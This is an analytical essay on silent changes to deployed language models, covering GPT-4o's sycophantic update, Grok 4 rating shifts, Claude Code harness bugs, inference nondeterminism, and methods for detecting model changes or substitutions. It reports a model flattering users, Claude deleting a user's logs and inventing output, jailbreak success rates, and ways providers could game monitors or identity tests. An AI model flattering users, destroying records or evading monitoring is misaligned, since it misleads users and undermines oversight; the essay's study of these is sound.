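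OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model, but a trial that measures approval is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

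The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, ChatGPT had used the name GPT-4o for the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a revised system prompt, and the old weights again. Someone who insisted on Saturday that ibuprofen couldn't affect blood pressure might have got a more agreeable answer than on the previous Wednesday, even if they asked the same thing and ChatGPT had stored the same information about them.

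OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it prominently. It promised to announce even small updates in future and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Unlike in the GPT-4 dispute, there is little doubt that the model had got worse in an important way, but the problem was again behaviour, since GPT-4o could presumably still disagree with people.

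### Grok 4 on the web and through the API

OpenAI eventually explained its update, but xAI published no explanation for a change in Grok 4 that autumn. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. The claim uses accepted ideas about evolution to present migration as a form of genetic erosion, a conclusion the science doesn't support.

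Between 27 October and 3 November 2025, the ratings Grok 4 gave on the web ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Between 8 and 11 November, they averaged 71 and barely varied. Through the API, they averaged about 25 in both periods. Grok correctly rated a basic evolutionary fact near 100 and a refuted theory near zero, so it hadn't become unreliable about evolution in general.

On 7 November, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had reposted a message citing internal sources about an update to Grok's system prompts. A new prompt is a plausible cause, but a different model could have produced the same result. When Scarso and colleagues tested more versions through the API later that month, Grok 4 Fast gave the claim 70 in all 20 runs, while the original Grok 4 averaged 24. Perhaps xAI had begun sending web users to the Fast version, in which case both the weights and the name shown to users would matter.

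The study covers only one disputed claim, and the researchers entered the web questions by hand, so the samples were small. They set the temperature to zero in the API but couldn't on the web. That difference might explain some of the scatter in October, but not the later move to a narrow range around 71.

The web and API versions could also differ in the opposite direction. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 75 through the API but answered zero in 13 of 15 web runs. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 web runs, while its API version gave it 25 every time. An API test of either model would have been a poor guide to what people saw on the website.

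### Three changes to Claude Code

In early 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that it had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problems to three changes. The changes also affected Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, and the software kit developers use to build their own agents. None changed the model's weights or affected the API.

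| Change | In effect, 2026 | Models | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | People who kept the default |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | People who resumed a session after an hour's break |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | People using the new prompt |

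Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that Claude Code seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the product, and users could switch back, but most stayed on medium. After further complaints, Anthropic concluded it had made the wrong trade-off and restored the higher default.

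The reasoning bug came from an attempt to reduce the processing needed to resume old sessions. When an agent makes several requests in quick succession, Anthropic's servers can reuse their earlier processing of the conversation, which they keep in a cache. After a long break the cache is empty, so the servers have to process the whole history again. To shorten that history, Anthropic intended Claude Code to remove old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, and then keep all new reasoning as usual.

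Instead, Claude Code removed the agent's older reasoning on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, Claude Code removed even the current turn's reasoning. Without this reasoning, the agent repeated itself and chose odd tools. Because the history kept changing, the servers also couldn't reuse earlier computation, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits unexpectedly quickly.

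The length limit was one instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot, so Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic found no problem in several weeks of testing. After the release, it ran broader tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction.

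That 3% is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it came from one of several evaluations and Anthropic gave no margin of error. Coverage such as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* calls it a 3% drop in quality, which suggests a general effect that Anthropic did not report. Still, the drop appeared in both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and it is striking that one sentence about length could affect coding.

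### How three changes looked like one worse model

A developer who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have seen none of these changes until 16 April. Another who kept the default and left sessions idle over long lunch breaks would have had less reasoning from 4 March and a forgetful agent from 26 March. The first would report that Claude was fine, and the second that it had been getting worse for weeks. Across thousands of such reports, the changes looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, and Anthropic couldn't at first tell the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback.

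The early explanations also covered only part of the problem. In mid-April, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had pointed to the lower default effort and adaptive thinking. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, had set effort to the maximum and still found the agent sloppy and repetitive for two weeks. The lower default could not have caused his problems, though the reasoning bug might have.

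Anthropic's testing didn't prevent the problems, for different reasons. The company had noticed the small loss from medium effort but underestimated how much users would mind. The reasoning bug appeared only after an hour of inactivity, so an automated test that runs straight through a task wouldn't trigger it. Many employees used internal versions of Claude Code, where an unrelated experiment made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

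The bug also got through reviews by people and by AI. When Anthropic later asked two models to review the faulty code again, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given access to all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. The company took more than a week to confirm the cause. For the length limit, the problem was that the first set of evaluations was too narrow.

Some users suspected that Anthropic had weakened Claude to save computing power. The company denied ever doing this intentionally, but said that demand had stretched its infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). Lower effort uses less computation, so saving resources may have been part of its appeal. But the reasoning bug fits this theory poorly, because it made the servers repeat work unnecessarily.

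Nolan also cites figures from the security company Veracode, which found vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks with Opus 4.7, 51% with Opus 4.1 and 50% with Sonnet 4.5. These figures are little help in measuring the decline, because they are nearly identical and compare different models rather than Claude Code before and after the changes.

### What the users' logs could and couldn't show

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD. On 2 April she published an analysis of her team's logs, covering 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* gives the number of files the agent read for each file it edited. That ratio is shown here alongside the changes that Anthropic later identified.

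| Period, 2026 | Files read per edit | Known changes in effect |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | None |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | Lower default effort, in the last four days |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | Lower default effort |

Laurenzo was right that the agent's behaviour had changed. It was reading less before it edited and rewriting whole files about twice as often. Lower effort could well have contributed in March, since Anthropic associates higher effort with reading more files. She published her findings while the reasoning bug was still active, three weeks before Anthropic's report.

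But Anthropic's three changes can't explain most of the drop in reading. The ratio had already fallen to 2.8 in a period when the default was lower for only four of 23 days. Even if the agent had read 6.6 files per edit until 4 March and none after that, the average for the period would have been about 5.5, assuming the edits were spread evenly. The data stop three days before the reasoning bug and more than three weeks before the length limit, so neither can have affected these figures. InfoQ's view that the symptoms closely match the three causes is therefore too generous to Anthropic's account.

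Laurenzo also estimated that reasoning had become about 67% shorter by late February. She couldn't measure all of it directly, so she used the length of a signature attached to each block of reasoning. In 7,146 cases where both the reasoning and the signature were available, their lengths correlated at 0.971, so the signature is a good guide to the reasoning's length, though it doesn't measure quality.

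She suspected a connection with Anthropic's decision to hide the reasoning from users, which it introduced between 5 and 12 March, at about the time complaints rose. Cherny replied that this changed only what the interface displayed, and that missing reasoning in saved logs could mislead an analysis. The lower default had taken effect on 4 March, so the timing of the complaints could not separate the effects of the two changes. Cherny's point about the logs doesn't account for the estimated fall in February, before Anthropic hid the reasoning, but he also pointed out that Opus 4.6 had introduced adaptive thinking on 9 February.

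Adaptive thinking may therefore be part of the missing explanation. Cherny acknowledged elsewhere that it sometimes allocated too little reasoning, and that Claude had done no reasoning at all in the turns where it made things up. He called this a bug under investigation, but Anthropic did not include it among the three causes in its later report. Laurenzo's team had also tried different effort settings without fixing the problem, which is further evidence that the default wasn't the only cause.

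Some of Laurenzo's other inferences were weaker. Reasoning seemed shortest at 5pm and 7pm Pacific time, and she took this as a sign that Anthropic was rationing it when demand was high, but different tasks at different hours could produce the same pattern. Her team's estimated costs rose from $345 in February to over $42,000 in March, but the team had deliberately started running more agents at once. She recognised this and tried to allow for it, but could only do so roughly because she was working from the same logs.

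The analysts also relied on the model they were criticising. Laurenzo had Opus 4.6 analyse the logs. Her collaborator Ben Vanik (benvanik) wrote in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* that Claude had produced his report and deleted most of his January logs, leaving only summaries for the period when he thought the agent worked well. The logs were good enough to show that something had changed in one team's work, but not to identify the cause. Complete logs from a fixed set of tasks, repeated every week, would have been much stronger evidence.

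### Misrouted requests and corrupted text in 2025

Claude users had similar problems the previous summer, but those also affected people who used the API directly, because the faults were in Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September.

From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a much longer context window, which made the responses worse. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased this share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

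About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even at the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 50 requests would have a 33% chance of at least one being misrouted (1 − 0.992⁵⁰), if each request were routed independently. But follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got a series of bad answers while others got none. A tester who sent a few dozen requests in one session could easily have missed the problem or greatly overestimated it.

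Another bug, introduced on 25 August, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might include a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious error. The bug affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

The remaining bug affected how Anthropic's software chose the next token. On Google's AI chips, the software found the most probable tokens with a fast, approximate method that sometimes returned completely wrong results. A temporary fix from December 2024 hid the problem until engineers removed the fix in late August. The error depended partly on how many requests a chip was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it also affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4.

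Pinning a snapshot would not have helped, because the weights were correct throughout. Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The company promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the systems that customers use. Seven months later it missed the Claude Code problems. These arose in the harness, and the reasoning bug appeared only after an hour's break.

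The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* concludes that apparent declines in a model often come from changes in tools or infrastructure. Both Anthropic cases fit, but the GPT-4o case doesn't, because OpenAI had changed the weights. Public reports cover only the problems that providers found and chose to explain, so they can't show how common each cause is.

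### The case for updating a live model

The ability to change a model without asking users also makes repairs faster. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy on a Sunday night by changing one prompt for everyone, then restored the old weights within about a day. If each user had needed to install the repair, many would have kept the flattering version for much longer. Anthropic also withdrew its length limit for everyone after four days.

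Updates can also make a model safer. Between March and June 2023, the share of 100 sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. When Chen and colleagues used a popular jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, that share fell from 78% to 31%. A developer who had pinned the March snapshot to avoid the formatting problem would also have kept its weaker defences. But over the same period, GPT-3.5 went from answering 2% of the sensitive questions to 8%, and it still answered 96% of them under the jailbreak.

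OpenAI argues that some problems appear only when many people use a model, because no set of tests can catch everything. This is a good reason to be able to change a live model quickly, and also to release changes to a few users first. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic said it would introduce risky changes gradually and allow more time to observe them. It also planned to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately.

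Even a repair can alter results that were fine. When Anthropic replaced its faulty method of choosing tokens, it warned that the correct version might treat some borderline tokens differently and a few users might need to adjust their settings. Harnesses also change for ordinary reasons. On 6 November 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that some long-running tool calls move to the background immediately, which could affect what an agent does while it waits.

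Developers whose product depends on an exact output format are usually better off pinning a snapshot and testing its replacement before switching. People who use a chatbot for everyday advice benefit more from automatic fixes. Pinning doesn't prevent change indefinitely, though. In 2023, OpenAI kept old snapshots available for only a few months, so developers who had pinned one had to move to a newer model when it expired.

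## Can an outsider check which model is being served?

Two servers can run the same weights and still give different answers to the same request, so an outsider who notices a difference can't assume that the provider has replaced the model. The provider may have stored the weights at lower precision, used different software, or had more customers at that moment.

### The same weights on many servers

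These differences are easiest to study in models with openly published weights, because many companies serve them under the same name. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The endpoints scored between 73.8 and 78.6 out of 100 on a composite of several benchmarks, and between 41.5% and 51.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, a gap of 9.5 points. Elsewhere the paper gives the AIME gap as 12.5 points, which doesn't match the scores in its table.

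AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 9.5 points is about three problems, and comparing the best and worst of 19 endpoints exaggerates chance differences. The difference between precision levels is more convincing. Gao and colleagues labelled 13 endpoints as BF16, a format with 16 bits per number, and six as eight-bit or "Turbo" versions. The six scored 9.0 points lower on AIME on average, which accounts for nearly all of the range. However, the labels may not be reliable. Gao and colleagues list Together AI's standard endpoint as BF16, while Abraham and Bucknall report that Together itself lists the same model as four-bit.

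Such differences may not show up on easy questions. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent short tests to competing providers of six open models. Nine providers of Llama 3.3 70B all scored 100% at classifying sentiment, but on multi-step maths the scores of 11 providers ranged from 40% to 75%. In larger tests, one company's version of the model scored close to normal on knowledge questions but far below normal on multi-step reasoning. More expensive providers tended to be faster but not more accurate, with a typical correlation between price and accuracy of only 0.05. Two endpoints that advertised the same precision could also differ sharply.

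### Hidden defaults in the software

Comparisons of live endpoints can't separate the effect of precision from the effects of everything else a company does differently. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) isolated the effect of the inference engine, the software that loads the weights and generates text. They ran five open models on five engines and a reference library, using the same type of processor, 16-bit precision, one request at a time and a temperature of zero throughout.

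The largest gap, 16.6 percentage points, was on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A small DeepSeek model scored 78.5% with the reference library and 61.9% with the engine Ollama. Two hidden defaults in Ollama explain most of the difference. The first involves the chat template, which turns a conversation into a single text with markers showing where each part begins. Pape and colleagues applied the template themselves, but Ollama still added an extra marker at the start. Removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. Ollama also penalised the model for repeating tokens, which may harm arithmetic because calculations often have to repeat numbers. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points.

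A user could correct both defaults after finding them. The remaining differences come from how each engine does its arithmetic, and Pape and colleagues found no engine that was consistently better or worse. Most of these differences were small on GSM8K, where a larger Qwen model's scores varied by less than 0.1 points across engines, but the same model's scores varied by 5.3 points on GPQA Diamond. The DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks also varied by 8.9 points between engines, so a safety test run on one engine may be a poor guide to how the same weights behave on another.

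### How other people's requests affect an answer

A server usually processes several customers' requests together, in a batch. The size of the batch can change an answer because it can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and rounding makes that order matter. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101.

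A language model computes each token's score from long sums. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a different batch size can make the software split these sums differently, which changes the scores slightly. This usually has no effect on the text. But if two tokens are almost tied, a different one may now score higher, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always chose the highest-scoring token.

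The AI company Thinking Machines Lab argues, in an analysis quoted by Willison (2025), that a model can give different answers to the same question mainly because the load on the server changes. Engineers had often blamed processors that finish parallel work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab published software that gives the same result for any batch size (the number of requests processed together), and LMSYS built on it for its own engine, SGLang. Without such software, a person who asks about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets at a busy hour may get a different answer from someone who asks the same question at night, even though nobody has changed the model.

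### Measuring the noise

Detecting a real change requires knowing how much answers vary without one. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) measured this for two models from the internet company Cloudflare. Each model makes decisions, such as whether an agent should call a tool, by picking one option from a fixed list. The researchers gave each model the same 2,400 questions and counted how many decisions changed.

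| What the researchers changed | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only restarted the server | 0–0.92% |
| The engine, at full precision | 0.25–0.67% |
| The batch size, from one to eight | 0.33–0.62% |
| Precision, to eight bits | 0.88–2.12% |
| Precision, to four bits | 3.50–5.79% |

The effect of four-bit quantization was clearly larger than every source of noise, but the smallest eight-bit effects were hard to distinguish from the largest restart effect. Restarting the vLLM engine changed up to 22 of the 2,400 decisions, while restarting llama.cpp changed none. The noise would probably be greater in ordinary use, because a long answer gives two runs far more chances to diverge than a single choice does.

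Someone who compares only accuracy would miss most of these changes. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, a four-bit version of the bigger model got only six fewer right than the original, even though 436 of its answers had become worse and almost as many had improved.

### Three ways to look for a change

An outsider can detect a change by repeating a fixed test, but this is expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. An outsider can instead collect many answers at two different times and compare their distributions. Some APIs also reveal the probabilities behind the text, which can change long before any answer does.

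Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a very cheap method of this kind. They send a prompt consisting of the letter "x" and request one token. Along with the token, the API returns the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest candidates. These fluctuate between identical requests, so the researchers take several samples from each of two periods and compare the averages:

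S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here *n* is the number of different tokens seen, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the earlier and later periods. To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, they shuffle the samples between the two periods many times and recalculate S each time. If the shuffled values are rarely as large as the real one, the model's output has probably changed. A single letter is enough because an update usually alters all the weights, which affects the output even for unrelated prompts.

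The researchers tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. They compared it with a test of 100 algebra questions and with Model Equality Testing, an earlier method that compares samples of text. The detection score in the table is the probability that a method gives a higher value to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection score | Yearly cost of hourly tests |
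|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The margins of error for the algebra questions and log probability tracking overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probability tracking is its lower cost. It was also better at detecting very small changes, including a single step of further training.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

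Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints run by seven of the providers, a rate of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year.

Nobody knows how many of these were real. To limit false alarms, the researchers required S to exceed 1.0, meaning that token probabilities had changed by an average factor of about 2.7, and to be far above the endpoint's usual variation. With such strict limits, they probably missed many subtle changes that the method can detect in the laboratory. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

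Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with open weights, partly because the researchers mostly monitored such models. But if all the OpenAI, xAI and Azure endpoints served closed models, open endpoints also changed more often, averaging about 1.1 changes per year compared with about 0.3 for closed ones. Anyone can download a fixed copy of an open-weight model, but a hosting company can still change how it runs the model.

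An outsider who detects a change learns very little about its cause. New weights, lower precision, a different processor or a revised system prompt could all produce the same jump in S. The jump also doesn't show whether answers got better or worse. On one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the software splits text.

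Some important changes would also leave the first token after "x" unchanged. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop earlier. A single letter also wouldn't trigger a biology classifier, so the method would probably have missed the changes to Fable 5's safeguards even if Anthropic's API had returned probabilities.

### When providers hide the probabilities

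Most endpoints don't offer the probabilities. When Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter, 23% returned them. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), a study of how agents choose actions, reports that the closed endpoints it tried, apart from two older GPT models, either rejected requests for probabilities or returned nothing usable. Access can also get worse. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes a one-token test impossible there, though not on OpenAI's own API.

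*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from its text output alone. The outsider looks for prompts on which two tokens tie for the highest score. At a very low temperature, the model picks each about half the time, and a tiny change to the model breaks the tie. If an update raises one token's score by 0.01 and the temperature is 0.001, the ratio of their probabilities becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, so an outsider who used to see both tokens now sees only one.

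The researchers found such prompts on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of these occurred when the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. Two more may have been connected to another entry in the same changelog, although they occurred at other companies.

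This method requires seeing the first token the model produces. The researchers couldn't do this on two Amazon endpoints for the gpt-oss models because Amazon hid the reasoning, as providers of many leading models also do. The method also requires a very low temperature, and GPT-6 Astra rejects any temperature setting. An outsider who wants to monitor such a model may have to go back to repeated tests, which are expensive.

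### Checking a model's identity

A change detector compares an endpoint with its own past, so it would miss a cheaper model that a company had served from the first day. This is a concern with resellers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements of API gateways that found silent downgrades and switches between models.

An outsider with a copy of the weights can run the advertised model and compare its output with the endpoint's. But *CertClaim* (2026), a paper on verifying coding agents, points out that many such tests use one reference configuration, so an honest provider's different settings can look like a different model.

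*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way round this. The auditor collects 200 replies and calculates how surprising the claimed model would find each one:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An unfamiliar temperature or system prompt tends to shift all the replies together, whereas a substitute model adds a few replies that remain surprising at any temperature. The auditor finds the temperature that best removes the shared shift, then counts the replies whose *z* is still above 3. The endpoint fails if this count is higher than any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would normally produce.

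In tests on 26 endpoints that the researchers considered honest, *API-TAIL* raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When one request in ten went to another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two earlier methods, calibrated to tolerate the same legitimate configurations, detected no substitutions in the settings where the researchers compared them. But *API-TAIL* failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model on its developer's own platform. Someone might also train a weaker model to fool an identity test, and researchers have shown that this is possible for some tests.

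Verification is much stronger when the provider cooperates. Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens match exactly when the provider and the verifier share the random seed used to pick them. With a shared seed, their method detects four-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens. An outsider can apply the method to an open model without a shared seed if the temperature is zero. A cryptographic proof could in principle establish that a provider ran a particular computation, but Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

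Apart from such proofs, all of these checks require a trusted copy of the model. Only Anthropic and the companies it works with have Claude's weights, and the same is true of OpenAI and GPT-6. For these models, an outsider can sometimes notice a change but has to trust the company about which model is running.

### What nine providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall examined how far that trust is based on public information. Their August 2026 scorecard has 29 questions for nine companies with their own APIs. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

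| What the researchers looked for | Providers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| A documented way to pin a snapshot | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias means | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to verify that the served system is the tested one | 0 |

OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but doesn't state which dated snapshot, such as the API's gpt-5-2025-08-07, produced them. Anthropic was the partial exception. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that it tested the final released snapshot, but some figures for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

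The model behind a chatbot is even harder to identify. None of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using. Six of the nine companies' terms of service restrict, or could plausibly restrict, benchmarking, which may discourage outsiders from testing the model themselves.

One person scored all the companies. A co-author later checked each score against the evidence but did not score the companies independently, so small differences in the ranking mean little. The zero in the last row is more reliable, because a single counterexample would have overturned it and the researchers searched for one. The scores describe what companies publish, which may differ from how carefully they manage versions internally.

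Abraham and Bucknall argue that these gaps reflect choices about documentation more than technical limits. They point to Replicate, a hosting company that identifies each deployment by a hash, a code calculated from its contents. Their argument seems right for the missing names and lists, which a company could publish now. But technical limits do make it hard to prove that a server is running the named snapshot, because the available proofs are far too slow for a leading model. Replicate's customers still have to trust that its server runs what the hash identifies.

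### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date for regulators and for businesses that build on the models. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from 2025, has more detailed measures on documentation, monitoring and reporting updates. A company could meet most of these duties without telling the public about each change.

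Abraham and Bucknall point out that the rules also don't clearly define when a company must disclose a change or repeat its tests, relying instead on words such as "material" and "substantial". The European Commission's guidelines offer a rough threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns further training. Rewriting a system prompt or redirecting requests takes almost no computing power, however much it changes the answers.

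### The case for disclosure triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing the vague terms with three triggers.

| Trigger | Example | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts move past a threshold | Update the documentation |
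| Component | A new system prompt, classifier, router or limit on reasoning | Log the change publicly within a set time |

The capability and drift triggers depend on thresholds that are difficult to set. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, just restarting a server changed up to 0.92% of decisions, so a drift threshold of 1% could produce many false alarms. A much higher threshold might miss a serious problem that affects few prompts. Providers could also tune their models to behave consistently on the official prompts while changing on others. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or keeping some secret, but accept that this would reduce gaming, not eliminate it. Monitoring can be gamed too, because a provider could recognise the prompt "x" and always return the old probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues think that being caught doing this would damage the provider's reputation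 more than the undisclosed update would.

The component trigger needs no threshold, and it would have covered the length limit in Claude Code's system prompt. Its main drawback is that a large provider may adjust prompts, filters and routing all the time, which would produce so many entries that customers could stop reading them. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to object to the expense, the exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing changes, though those products usually change less often than a chatbot.

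Providers also have legitimate reasons for some secrecy. Researchers have used log probabilities to reconstruct hidden prompts and work out details of a model's internal structure, which a company could reasonably want to keep from competitors. Publishing a classifier's exact rules could help people evade it. But a dated note that the biology classifier has changed would reveal far less than the rules and would help a researcher whose results shifted that week.

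Such a log would be most useful alongside outside monitoring. A provider could leave out a change, and for a closed model nobody outside could prove what had happened. But if the probabilities jumped on a day with no entry, customers and regulators would at least have a specific date to ask about. In the Together AI case, there was a public entry, and it explained a jump that the researchers had found from outside.

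## How can two models be compared fairly?

Even when a tester knows exactly which snapshots answered, how the models are set up can determine which one scores higher. The table gives invented results for two models on the same tasks.

| Invented example | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 points, $0.50 per task | 74 points, $1.00 per task |
| Model B | 72 points, $1.00 per task | 73 points, $1.80 per task |

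Suppose model A runs at medium effort by default and model B at high. When both run at medium, B leads by two points, but when both run at high, A leads by one. When each runs at its provider's default, B leads by three. A leads by one when each model runs at its best settings, and by two when each has a budget of $1 per task. Each of these results is correct for the conditions under which the models were compared.

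### The same settings or each provider's defaults

Giving both models the same settings shows which does better in one setup. A developer who has built a harness and wants to replace the model inside it needs to know this. Matching the settings also rules out the most obvious alternative explanations for a gap in performance.

Even a shared setting may suit one model better than the other. This problem affects temperature as well as effort labels, although temperature looks like a neutral number. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models on 500 software repairs. They used two harnesses, R2E-Gym and their own nano-agent, and ran each model both at its developers' suggested temperature and at zero.

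In R2E-Gym, Mistral's Devstral-2 scored 34.9% at its suggested temperature of 0.2, and DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% at its suggested temperature of 1.0. With both temperatures at zero, Devstral scored 35.4% and DeepSWE 19.2%. A tester who set both to zero for fairness would have run DeepSWE at a temperature its developers don't suggest, and widened the gap from half a point to 16 points.

Testing each model with its provider's default settings avoids this kind of mismatch and shows what customers get if they don't change the settings, as many don't. It also gives the tester fewer chances to favour one model, even by accident. But a default is partly a commercial decision about speed and cost, and a provider could raise its default effort to score better in such tests. B's three-point lead is useful to someone choosing between the two products with their default settings, but it is poor evidence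 that B's weights are better.

### Each model at its best

A model may fail a test because of a poor setup. Testing each model in its strongest configuration reduces that risk, even if the two configurations then differ.

In February 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested whether models would have longer time horizons in their developers' own coding products than in METR's general-purpose harnesses. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. METR resampled the results many times to see how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simple ReAct harness in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give. GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's more elaborate Triframe harness in only 14.5%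 of the samples. Neither difference was statistically significant.

METR's preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with the ReAct harness than with Triframe, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe. If so, testing both models in the same harness would have favoured one of them.

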